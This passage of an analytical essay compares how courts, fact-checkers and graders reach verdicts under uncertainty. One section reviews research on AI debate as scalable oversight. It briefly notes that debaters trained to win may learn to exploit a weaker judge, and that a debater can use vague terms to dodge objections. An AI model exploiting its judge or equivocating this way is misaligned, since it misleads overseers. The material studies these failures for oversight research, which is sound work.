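In the US the builder would probably lose. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). The Philadelphia Inquirer had published five articles linking Maurice Hepps and his chain of drink and snack stores to organised crime. Pennsylvania law, much like English law, presumed that damaging statements were false and made the publisher prove them true. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires a private person who seeks damages from a newspaper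 over statements on a matter of public concern to prove that the statements were false.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that either rule would produce some wrong results. Imagine 100 such stories that nobody can prove or disprove, of which 70 happen to be true. Putting the burden of proof on publishers would make them liable for the 70 true stories, while putting it on the people accused would leave 30 of them with no compensation for false ones. A court can't compare these totals, because it doesn't know that the split is 70 to 30. O'Connor therefore chose on constitutional grounds, deciding that it was more important to avoid punishing true speech.

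The rule burdens people like Hepps. It is hard to prove that one has no links to organised crime, and a Pennsylvania law let the reporters keep their sources secret. The majority acknowledged that the law made Hepps's task harder but didn't think it justified a different rule.

Graders make the same choice, often without discussing it. NewsBench's default of "true" resembles the American rule, while the default of "inaccurate" for Google's Parametric questions is closer to the English one.

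The probability account, however, doesn't easily explain why the burden matters so much in civil cases. If the bribery story is 51% likely to be true, the newspaper should win in both countries. If it is 49% likely, the newspaper should fail to prove truth in England, and the builder should succeed in proving falsity in America. The two countries should reach different answers only when the probability is exactly 50%. The most likely explanation is that judges and jurors with very little evidence conclude that neither side has proved its claim, rather than settling on a figure like 51%.

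### Two puzzles about probability

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised two further problems for the probability account in the 1970s. In the first, someone has to prove more than one thing. Suppose a cyclist must show that a driver ran a red light and that the crash caused her back injury. Each is 70% likely, so she has proved both by the civil standard. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is

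0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Her case as a whole is more likely false than true, even though she has proved each element. A third element at 70% would lower the probability that it is true to 34%.

The puzzle is less severe when the elements are connected, as they often are. If two facts are each 70% likely, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Some defenders of the probability account therefore say that courts should assess the whole story against all the evidence instead of multiplying the probabilities of its elements.

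Edward Cheng, a law professor, suggests comparing the cyclist's case with each specific alternative. The chance that the driver ran the light but didn't cause the injury is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The chance that he caused the injury but didn't run the light is also 21%, and the chance that he did neither is 9%. The cyclist's version, at 49%, is more likely than any of the three. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that this splits up the defence, because the driver only needs one of the three alternatives to be true, and together they come to 51%.

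A grader has the same problem with a sentence that makes two claims. The grader could pass each claim separately and still have good reason to fail the whole sentence.

The second puzzle comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator, who is 50.1% likely not to have paid. By the civil standard they should win. They should also win against everyone else, and so collect 1,000 admission fees even though they admit that 499 people have already paid.

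Most people find this absurd, but the number of mistakes can't be the reason, because the court would make 499 mistakes if it ruled against all 1,000 spectators and 501 if it ruled for all of them.

One reply is that courts should distrust a case with so little evidence, because a claimant who offers only a statistic may be hiding something or may not have looked for more. This works well when better evidence should exist, but it doesn't help with the rodeo, where the lack of evidence is part of the hypothetical. Another reply is that if the court made spectators pay whether or not they had bought admission, its rulings would give nobody a reason to buy it.

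A third reply is that the statistic doesn't help to distinguish spectators who paid from those who didn't, because the organisers could produce the same figures against either. The likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the evidence is equally probable whether the accusation is true or false. Critics dispute that value, but the reply identifies what seems wrong with the lawsuit.

A few scholars instead think the intuition is a prejudice. They point out that eyewitnesses, whom juries readily believe, are often mistaken. Some American appeals courts have also upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match found by searching a database, so courts don't reject all statistical proof.

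The rodeo case closely resembles automated grading, where a grader can be right most of the time by approving every claim unread. A base rate is a sensible starting point, but the verdict on a particular claim should also depend on evidence about that claim.

### Comparing whole explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that the probability account misdescribes what courts do. On their view, a court compares how well the two sides' explanations account for the evidence, and in a civil case the better explanation wins. To convict in a criminal case, the court needs a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one on which the defendant is innocent. Psychologists have proposed a similar account of jurors, who seem to build stories from the evidence and choose between them by their coherence, completeness and fit.

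This account avoids the multiplication in the first puzzle. The cyclist offers one story, in which the driver ran the light and injured her, and the court compares it with the driver's story. The account also gives a natural answer to the second puzzle. "He paid" and "he climbed the fence" fit the attendance figures about equally well, so the figures give little reason to prefer either story about a particular spectator.

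The main objection is that the better of two explanations can still be improbable. Suppose the cyclist's story is 40% likely, the driver's is 30% likely, and the remaining 30% covers possibilities neither side raised. If the court picks the better story, the cyclist wins although her story is probably false. The court could consider the possibilities nobody raised, but if it adds all the alternatives together, it is again asking whether her story is more likely than not. It is also unclear how implausible a story of innocence must be before a jury can ignore it. The probability account at least bases the strictness of the standard on how harmful mistakes would be.

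The two approaches may be more useful together. A grader that counted sources would find many websites that agree with the claim that half of all marriages end in divorce. A grader that compared explanations would consider whether each website checked the figure or they all copied it from the same place. If copying is the better explanation, the hundredth website adds almost no evidence. The grader would still need a probability threshold to decide how much doubt to accept.

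### How often do courts disagree or get it wrong?

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries were trying before them. Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with 318 trials held in four places in 2000 and 2001. These judges recorded their own verdicts before hearing the jury's. For the comparison below, both studies counted half of the hung juries, those that couldn't agree, as convictions and half as acquittals.

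| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Judges and juries both usually convict, so they would often agree by chance. Spencer corrected for this by calculating kappa, leaving out the hung juries, and got 0.47 for the older study and 0.38 for the newer one. The newer study's figure is about as low as the agreement among NewsBench's fact-checkers (an alpha of 0.39), even though judge and jury had sat through the same trial.

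Much of the disagreement between judges and juries seems to be about the threshold for conviction. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. Among cases that the judge rated in the middle, only the judge would have convicted in 35 and only the jury convicted in 10. Among cases that the jurors rated in the middle, the numbers were 37 and 10. The complexity of the case explained little. Jurors therefore appear to demand more proof than judges. The jurors in the 1971 survey named a lower figure than judges did, however, so the threshold people state may not be the one they apply.

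These results have limits. The judges knew that their answers wouldn't send anyone to prison. The researchers chose two of the four places because of concerns about hung juries there. Agreement also varied by place, from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona.

Agreement also isn't accuracy, but Spencer shows that it can put a limit on accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

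agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Without the hung juries, agreement in the newer study was 77%, which gives an accuracy a of about 0.87. An accuracy of 0.13 would fit equally well, but Spencer sets it aside. The true figure for juries is probably lower, because judge and jury hear the same misleading witnesses and so will sometimes make the same mistake, and because judges may be somewhat more accurate than juries. With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that about 10% of the convictions were wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. He warns against applying his figures to other courts.

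The same method works for graders when there is no answer key. Two NewsBench specialists would agree on about 80% of claims. If they are equally accurate and don't tend to make opposite mistakes, each is right on at most about 89% of them.

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, the legal system had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. This figure undercounts the innocent, because lawyers and courts search hardest for mistakes while a prisoner faces execution. Many prisoners have their sentences reduced to life in prison, and their exoneration rate then falls to about an eighth of what it was.

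Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They used it to estimate what share of prisoners the courts would have exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution. The estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. This is doubtful, because courts probably try harder to avoid executing people who may be innocent, and they may reduce a sentence because they doubt the prisoner's guilt. These two effects would bias the estimate in opposite directions. When Gross and colleagues instead assumed that nobody executed would have been exonerated and that prisoners with reduced sentences were twice as likely as average to be, the estimate rose from 4.1% to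 4.4%. Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But some innocent prisoners are never exonerated, so Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% conservative. The estimate doesn't apply to other crimes, where the police and courts work differently.

Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross and colleagues point out that this figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all for murder and rape, by the number of all felony convictions, most of which nobody had re-examined. A developer who counts only the errors that users report would make the same mistake.

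### What "not proved" leaves open

The court hasn't shown that the builder is honest if the newspaper loses the bribery case in England, or that he paid a bribe if he loses in America. Similarly, an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. A defendant who is 70% likely to have committed an assault should be acquitted in a criminal court but lose a civil claim over the same assault. Spencer therefore distinguishes two meanings of a "correct" verdict. An acquittal for lack of evidence is procedurally correct even if someone with perfect information would have convicted.

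Weak evidence for a claim also isn't strong evidence against it. A rumour that the defendant spent the evening in a bar does little to show that he was there, but it does even less to show that he wasn't. Similarly, a grader that finds only one poor source for a claim hasn't shown that the claim is false. If it has to answer "false", it should record that the verdict is a default, so that nobody later mistakes a lack of good evidence for a refutation.

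Appeals correct only a limited share of factual mistakes, because appeal courts mostly review whether the trial court applied the law properly and are reluctant to overrule a judge or jury who saw the witnesses. Gross and colleagues report that about 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, in hearings where nobody presents evidence. Few of these convictions get any review, and the appeals usually don't concern guilt.

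Some court decisions, such as adoptions, are almost impossible to undo. Suesspicious Minds, a blog on English family law, quotes a 2009 appeal ruling that courts will set aside a lawful adoption only in "highly exceptional and very particular circumstances". Even if the original finding against the parents was wrong, reopening the adoption could take a child from the only family they remember.

Judges also get little chance to learn from their errors. In a 2013 speech published by the UK Supreme Court, a former trial judge said that judges in child-protection cases rarely find out what happened next, but that "mistakes there must have been". Developers can learn from their errors more easily because they can store the evidence behind each verdict, recheck a random sample, and change a verdict when better evidence appears, usually without disrupting anyone's life.

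## Does argument between opposing sides bring out the truth?

A court can weigh only the evidence someone has found, and legal systems differ on who should look for it. In the adversarial procedure used in England and the United States, each side investigates, calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's, while the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure used in countries such as France and Germany, a judge leads the inquiry and does much of the questioning, though most systems combine features of both procedures.

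People who favour the adversarial procedure say that each side has a reason to find what the other hides. A defence lawyer will track down a witness the police ignored, because otherwise the client may go to prison. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller added in the 1950s that someone who investigates alone tends to recognise a familiar pattern early and then stop weighing whatever doesn't fit it. He argued that having an advocate for each side keeps both accounts under consideration until the end of the case.

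People who favour an inquiry led by a judge reply that an advocate's job is to win. Advocates leave out what hurts their case, and they can do more for clients who can pay more. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), participants in experiments nevertheless prefer adversarial procedures, whichever system their own country uses. That may only mean people like to control their own case.

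### What silence reveals

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want to sway the decision. They assumed that these people can hide evidence but can't fake it.

For example, suppose a company has tested its supplement and scored the benefit from 0 to 4, with each score equally likely. It can publish the score or say nothing, and it wants buyers to think the score is high. A sceptical buyer can work out what silence means:

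| Scores that silence could hide | Buyer's estimate if the company is silent | Scores the company would rather publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The company publishes every score except 0, so a buyer who sees no score can infer that it is 0. The buyer therefore always learns the score from one interested party, without hearing from an opponent. This works because the buyer assumes that a company that publishes no score is hiding bad news. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, calls this assumption scepticism.

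A trusting buyer learns less. If she keeps assuming a score of 2 when the company is silent, the company will hide a 0 or a 1. But suppose a rival also knows the score and wants buyers to think it is low. Then one side gains by correcting her whenever she is wrong, so the rival will publish a 0 or a 1 and the company will publish a 3 or a 4.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between the parties may be unnecessary to bring out the truth if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

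### Two advocates or one investigator?

In that example, the parties already have the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to get someone to look for evidence. They assume that pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard anyone searched.

Suppose there are two places to look, one for evidence that a builder paid a bribe and one for evidence that he didn't, and each search succeeds half the time. If only one search succeeds, the court rules for the side its evidence supports. If both succeed or both fail, the court does nothing.

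If a neutral investigator earns a bonus when the court rules for either side, one search gives a 50% chance of earning it. A second search leaves the chance at 50% (¼ + ¼), because the court rules for a side only if exactly one of the two searches succeeds. The second search takes effort and gains the investigator nothing, however large the bonus. If the bonus is instead paid when the court does nothing, the investigator does best by not searching.

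If each side has an advocate who earns a bonus for winning, a large enough bonus will get both searches done. An advocate whose opponent searches can't win without searching too, and has a 25% chance of winning by doing so. The argument is weaker for investigators who care about their reputation or take pride in being thorough, as many judges presumably do.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the economist Hyun Song Shin found that the adversarial procedure can be better than the inquisitorial one even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. One advantage is that the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence, and then count that party's silence against it. In the Hepps case, the Supreme Court rejected a libel rule that made newspapers prove their stories were true. By Shin's reasoning, that rule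 was better at extracting information than the one that replaced it.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real decision-makers are often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment using a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

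Even a sceptical buyer may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the supplement company ran a test, and buyers would otherwise expect a score of 2. If the company hides a 0 or a 1, silence has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the buyer's best estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.7 = 1.57

A company with a score of 1 does better by staying silent, because it can pass for a company that never ran a test.

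Evidence also costs money to produce. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a second party can then leave a decision-maker, such as a judge, worse off, even if the two parties want opposite outcomes. A party that stays silent to save money expects the judge to think its case is weaker than it is. If it has an opponent, it also expects the opponent's evidence or silence to move the judge part of the way back towards the truth, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs money instead, for instance because courts fine people who conceal it.

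Unequal resources can bias the result. Suppose a roof repair really costs £100,000, and builders' estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between £80,000 and £120,000. Each side gets nine estimates and submits the one that helps it most. On average the claimant submits £116,000 and the defendant £84,000, so a judge who splits the difference arrives at £100,000 on average. If the defendant can afford only one estimate, it averages £100,000, and the judge's average figure rises to £108,000.

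Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence, and found that neither was always better. For criminal trials, Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower cost. But judge-led inquiry may be better because the state controls what it spends on investigation, while an adversarial defence depends largely on the defendant's wealth.

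Perhaps the most important assumption is that nobody can lie about the evidence. This is nearly true of a bank statement, but a witness can lie about what they remember. Cross-examination is supposed to help with this, but without safeguards it can make the court's decisions worse. Fluet and Lanzi show this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, using a model in which a lawyer questions the other side to persuade the court that the other side withheld something.

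### Laboratory trials

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments in the early 1970s. One tested Fuller's argument about early conclusions. Participants judged an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and some first read about other cases that led them to expect guilt. One person presented all the evidence to some participants, while two opposing advocates presented the same evidence to others. The expectation of guilt affected the verdict less when there were two advocates.

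But in another of their experiments, law students playing lawyers could buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, students who represented one side searched harder. The judge then heard facts that were more evenly balanced than those in the case as a whole, so a weak case looked stronger than it was.

In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared how well judge-led and adversarial procedures uncover a hidden fact. Participants acted out disputes in which either the judge or the parties asked the questions. When one party knew the fact and the other had no hint of it, the judge-led procedure did better, which makes sense because a party can't ask about something they don't suspect. When the other party had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better.

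### A court for science

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to settle disputed facts behind public decisions. Scientists on each side would present their case and question each other before a panel of neutral scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would report on the facts and leave questions of values to elected politicians.

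An American government task force recommended a trial of the idea in 1976, but the court never became established. Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute about a high-voltage power line, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it should decide. Their disagreement was predictable, because a panel could estimate the line's effects on health, but whether the line is "safe" also depends on how much risk people should accept.

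### The $100,000 debate about Covid-19

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts a private debate that came closer to Kantrowitz's plan. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which tries to answer disputed questions by assigning a likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer, took the bet on the origin of Covid-19, though the stake was a large share of his savings. Rootclaim argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Miller that it passed naturally from animals to people at a market there.

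The two sides chose two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician with experience in virology. They paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. There were three sessions, each with long presentations from both sides and three hours of questions from the judges and the opponents.

The questioning did test evidence that one side alone might have left unchallenged. Rootclaim cited a patient with no link to the market who had apparently fallen ill on December 8, three days before the first confirmed market case. Miller replied that the man had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught the virus there about a week later.

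Both judges decided for Miller. Wilf didn't change his mind, and Rootclaim published a new analysis that favoured a laboratory leak even more strongly. Wilf (2024), *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that his side avoided extreme probabilities while Miller didn't. For example, Rootclaim gave a 1 in 20 chance that an unusual feature of the virus evolved naturally, although Wilf says he could have argued for 1 in a million. Miller gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a leaked virus would first appear at the market.

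If those were the only two pieces of evidence, and each were certain under the other theory, Rootclaim's cautious figure would make the odds 10,000 / 20, or 500 to 1 for Miller. The bolder figure would make them 1,000,000 / 10,000, or 100 to 1 for Rootclaim. A side can therefore be at a disadvantage in an adversarial contest if it admits uncertainty. However, both judges said they relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and used calculations only as a supplement.

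The calculations varied too widely to inspire much confidence. Astral Codex Ten compared six people's final odds, which differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's were the most extreme, but he later said he had meant them as a joke at Rootclaim's expense, according to the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Estimates from people who hadn't taken part in the debate still differed by a factor of about 50.

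Wilf also thought that Miller's exceptional memory and speaking skills might have distracted the judges from the larger picture, and he now wants to hold such debates in writing. That would be sensible, though Miller may also have won because he knew more. *Evidence and Echoes*, a teaching case from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, points out that the origin of the virus is still unknown, so nobody can check the verdict against the truth.

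### AI systems that argue before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If one system says a 300-page lease lets the tenant leave early, the other can point to the clause that forbids it, and the judge only has to read that clause.

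They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A simple program acted as the judge and was given only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, so the test was close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts studied.

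Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Software marked which quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Those models are now old, but the design still matters because the debaters had information the judges lacked.

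Later tests without that advantage gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these tests and add a large experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also discuss an earlier study with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for a true answer about half the time and a false one otherwise.

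| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, claims about Covid-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, claims about unfamiliar technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half sceptical of them. They judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, and could ask questions in both. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics it was about 5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

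Debate mainly protected people from bad advice. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Earlier experiments suggest one reason is that many mistakes with a single adviser happen because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

This means that the benefit depends on how often the adviser would have been honest. The published figures imply that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If h is the share of honest advice, a single adviser matches debate when

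0.84h + 0.37(1 − h) = 0.70

so h is about 0.70. An adviser that is honest more often than that would beat debate, assuming that people trusted it as much as they did in the study. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, which is the situation Irving and his co-authors had in mind.

The judges also remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser, while someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

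Debate probably helped less than Carro and colleagues' results suggest. Their debate group started at only 41% correct, while their other main groups started near 50%. Some of that gap was probably bad luck, and people who were partly guessing would have moved closer to 50% just by guessing again. The group finished at 57.6% (53 of 92 people), which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. But people in another part of the experiment improved from 52% to 63% after reading a debate. That gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real effect more plausible. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards didn't help, although combining several people's votes did.

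Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, did not significantly change the accuracy of four other commercial models, and lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a weak automated judge will benefit from hearing both sides.

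Weak judges may do better if the debaters cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, the method improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' results by about 3%. The weakest judge may have found it easier to check an agreed answer than to choose between two polished arguments.

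Debate also becomes less reliable as the debaters grow more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Training debaters to win may also teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which this happened, and another in which models trained through debate cheated less than models trained with a standard method.

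### Can debate settle an ambiguous claim?

Debate works best when one side can produce a fact that settles the question, but an ambiguous claim may have no such fact. In a debate about the divorce claim, one side could cite the ratio of divorces to weddings and the other could cite the projection for first marriages. Even if both figures were accurate, the judge would still need a rule for choosing between the two readings.

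The Thompson case had the same problem. Nobody disputed the size of his loans, but argument in three courts didn't settle whether his statement was false.

The economic theory helps little here because, as Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz point out, much of it concerns how the parties produce evidence rather than how the court then decides. The experiments also mostly avoid ambiguity. Rahman and colleagues chose claims that could be verified as true or false using reliable sources. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent general position, to prevent the two from using loose wording to say much the same thing.

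Ambiguity can also help a dishonest debater. In a study of debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a debater could use a vague term, wait for the objection, and then choose whichever meaning avoided it. For AI debates, they proposed letting the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater, which would have to explain the term without knowing what objection was coming.

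Debate could still help to identify the possible readings of a claim. Each side has a reason to look for the reading that favours it, so two debaters are likely to find meanings that a single grader would miss. A developer could have them argue in the order that courts follow in defamation cases, first about the meaning and then, once the judge has settled on one or more readings, about the facts. The judge could then give a verdict on each reading instead of declaring one debater the winner.

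## How do fact-checkers and crowds reach a verdict?

Most fact-checking organisations work without opposing advocates. At PolitiFact, an American site founded in 2007, a reporter investigates a claim and editors vote on a rating on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire". In February 2012 PolitiFact gave the same sentence two different ratings within ten days and published its reasons both times.

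### One claim at PolitiFact

Senator Marco Rubio told a conservative conference that "the majority of Americans are conservatives". His evidence was a joke that liberals never admit to being liberals. PolitiFact (2012) chose to check this statement and one other from his speech. The site can't check everything, so it looks for claims that are verifiable and significant, that people are likely to repeat, and that sound wrong or would make a typical listener wonder if they're true.

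PolitiFact's current rules, *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, put the burden of proof on the speaker and have editors rate a statement on what was known when the speaker made it. To check Rubio's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative, the reporter used a Gallup poll in which 40% called themselves conservative, making conservatives the largest group but not a majority. The first article, preserved in PolitiFact's *Archive of fact-check on Marco Rubio* (2012), treated this discrepancy as a "nit" and rated the claim "mostly true".

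Many readers and the television host Rachel Maddow objected. The revised article, Holan's *A majority of Americans are conservative, Marco Rubio says* (2012), added two polls and lowered the rating to "half true".

| Poll | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2011 | 40% | 35% | 21% |
| American National Election Studies, 2008 (25% hadn't thought much about it) | 32% | 22% | 22% |
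| Battleground Poll, November 2011 | 61% | 2% | 34% |

The Battleground Poll doesn't offer "moderate" as an answer because its pollsters think the option lets people avoid a hard choice. The 2% who gave that answer volunteered it. Another pollster told Holan that a valid question has to include the option. Whether the literal claim is true therefore depends on how one thinks pollsters should ask the question.

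Holan wrote that the dispute with readers was about whether to judge Rubio's literal statement or his underlying point, that conservatives outnumber liberals. All three polls support the underlying point, but only one supports the literal statement. "Half true" is roughly an average of the two readings.

### The editors' vote

At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and agrees on one with an editor. Two more editors then join them, and the final rating needs votes from two of the three editors. Nieman Lab (2012) reported that PolitiFact was adding structure to these decisions in August 2012 in response to criticism. A journalist watched one of the meetings for CJR's *How 'half true' happens* (2012).

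Governor Nikki Haley claimed that "President Obama and his National Labor Relations Board" had sued the aircraft maker Boeing. The editors first asked whether this was literally true and agreed that it wasn't, since the board had filed a complaint that led to a hearing rather than a lawsuit. They then asked whether it could be read another way. "Sued" might be shorthand for a similar process, and a president might fairly be held responsible for a board whose members he appoints. They reviewed the reply from Haley's spokesman and briefly considered their past ratings of similar claims, which they call their "jurisprudence", before rating the claim "half true".

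The burden of proof, the use of precedent, the panel vote and the cut-off date for evidence all resemble a court's, although PolitiFact has not always found the cut-off easy to apply. It changed its rating of a claim by Hillary Clinton about classified e-mails after the FBI director released new information. According to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*, PolitiFact explained that it hadn't had this information earlier but Clinton had. That is a sensible reason to hold her responsible, but it means judging the claim by what the speaker knew instead of what the public knew.

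A speaker whose claim PolitiFact checks has far fewer rights than a defendant in court. PolitiFact itself chooses the claim, gathers the evidence and decides the verdict. It tries to contact every speaker, but it holds no hearing where the speaker can question its experts. Neither Rubio article lists an interview with him or his staff among its sources. PolitiFact also states no standard of proof, and its scale has no label for a claim that nobody can prove or disprove.

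There is no independent appeal either. Anyone can e-mail a complaint, and this sometimes works. A columnist says his rating was raised from "false" to "half true" about a day after he wrote in (Smith's *PolitiFact Revises Erroneous Verdict that Smith Assertion was “False”*). PolitiFact marks such changes and keeps the old version online. But the people who made the decision also review it, and they may ignore complaints they consider baseless. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers, accepts complaints about significant breaches of its principles, so a rating that is merely wrong probably wouldn't qualify.

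In 2012, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, estimated that the national site had revised about ten ratings, according to Poynter's *PolitiFact walks back second ruling in a month*. Two of those revisions came within about a month, both after public complaints. Claims that attract less attention may get less scrutiny, so a low number of revisions is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Can fact-checking be objective?

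In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers' methods are too unsound to settle political disputes. They objected to how fact-checkers select statements, to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions about events that haven't happened. They thought these practices rested on an assumption that facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker must be wrong.

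Selection bias is a valid objection to using PolitiFact's ratings to compare politicians. PolitiFact picks claims that sound wrong, doesn't count how many it takes from each party, and more often checks the party in power. Suppose two parties each make 100 false statements in a year, and PolitiFact checks 40 from the governing party and 20 from the opposition. Even if all 60 ratings are correct, its archive will contain twice as many falsehoods from the governing party, although both parties made the same number.

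PolitiFact says it looks at the individual facts in a statement and then rates its overall accuracy, but it gives no rule for weighing them. Its founder wrote in *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007) that truth in politics "is not black and white", and its editors use a checklist that includes whether a statement has another reading. The charge that fact-checkers think facts are unambiguous therefore seems less fair, though they still have to fit any ambiguity they find into one label.

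In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from examples drawn from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. In her view, fact-checking is worthwhile as long as politicians continue to deceive people in unambiguous ways.

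Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree only because they share political biases. His logic is sound, and matching verdicts also may not be independent, because PolitiFact's reporters normally review what other fact-checkers have already found. Still, consistency is evidence that ratings aren't arbitrary. Amazeen's case is strongest for plain fabrications, and Uscinski's is strongest for disputed causal claims.

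### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

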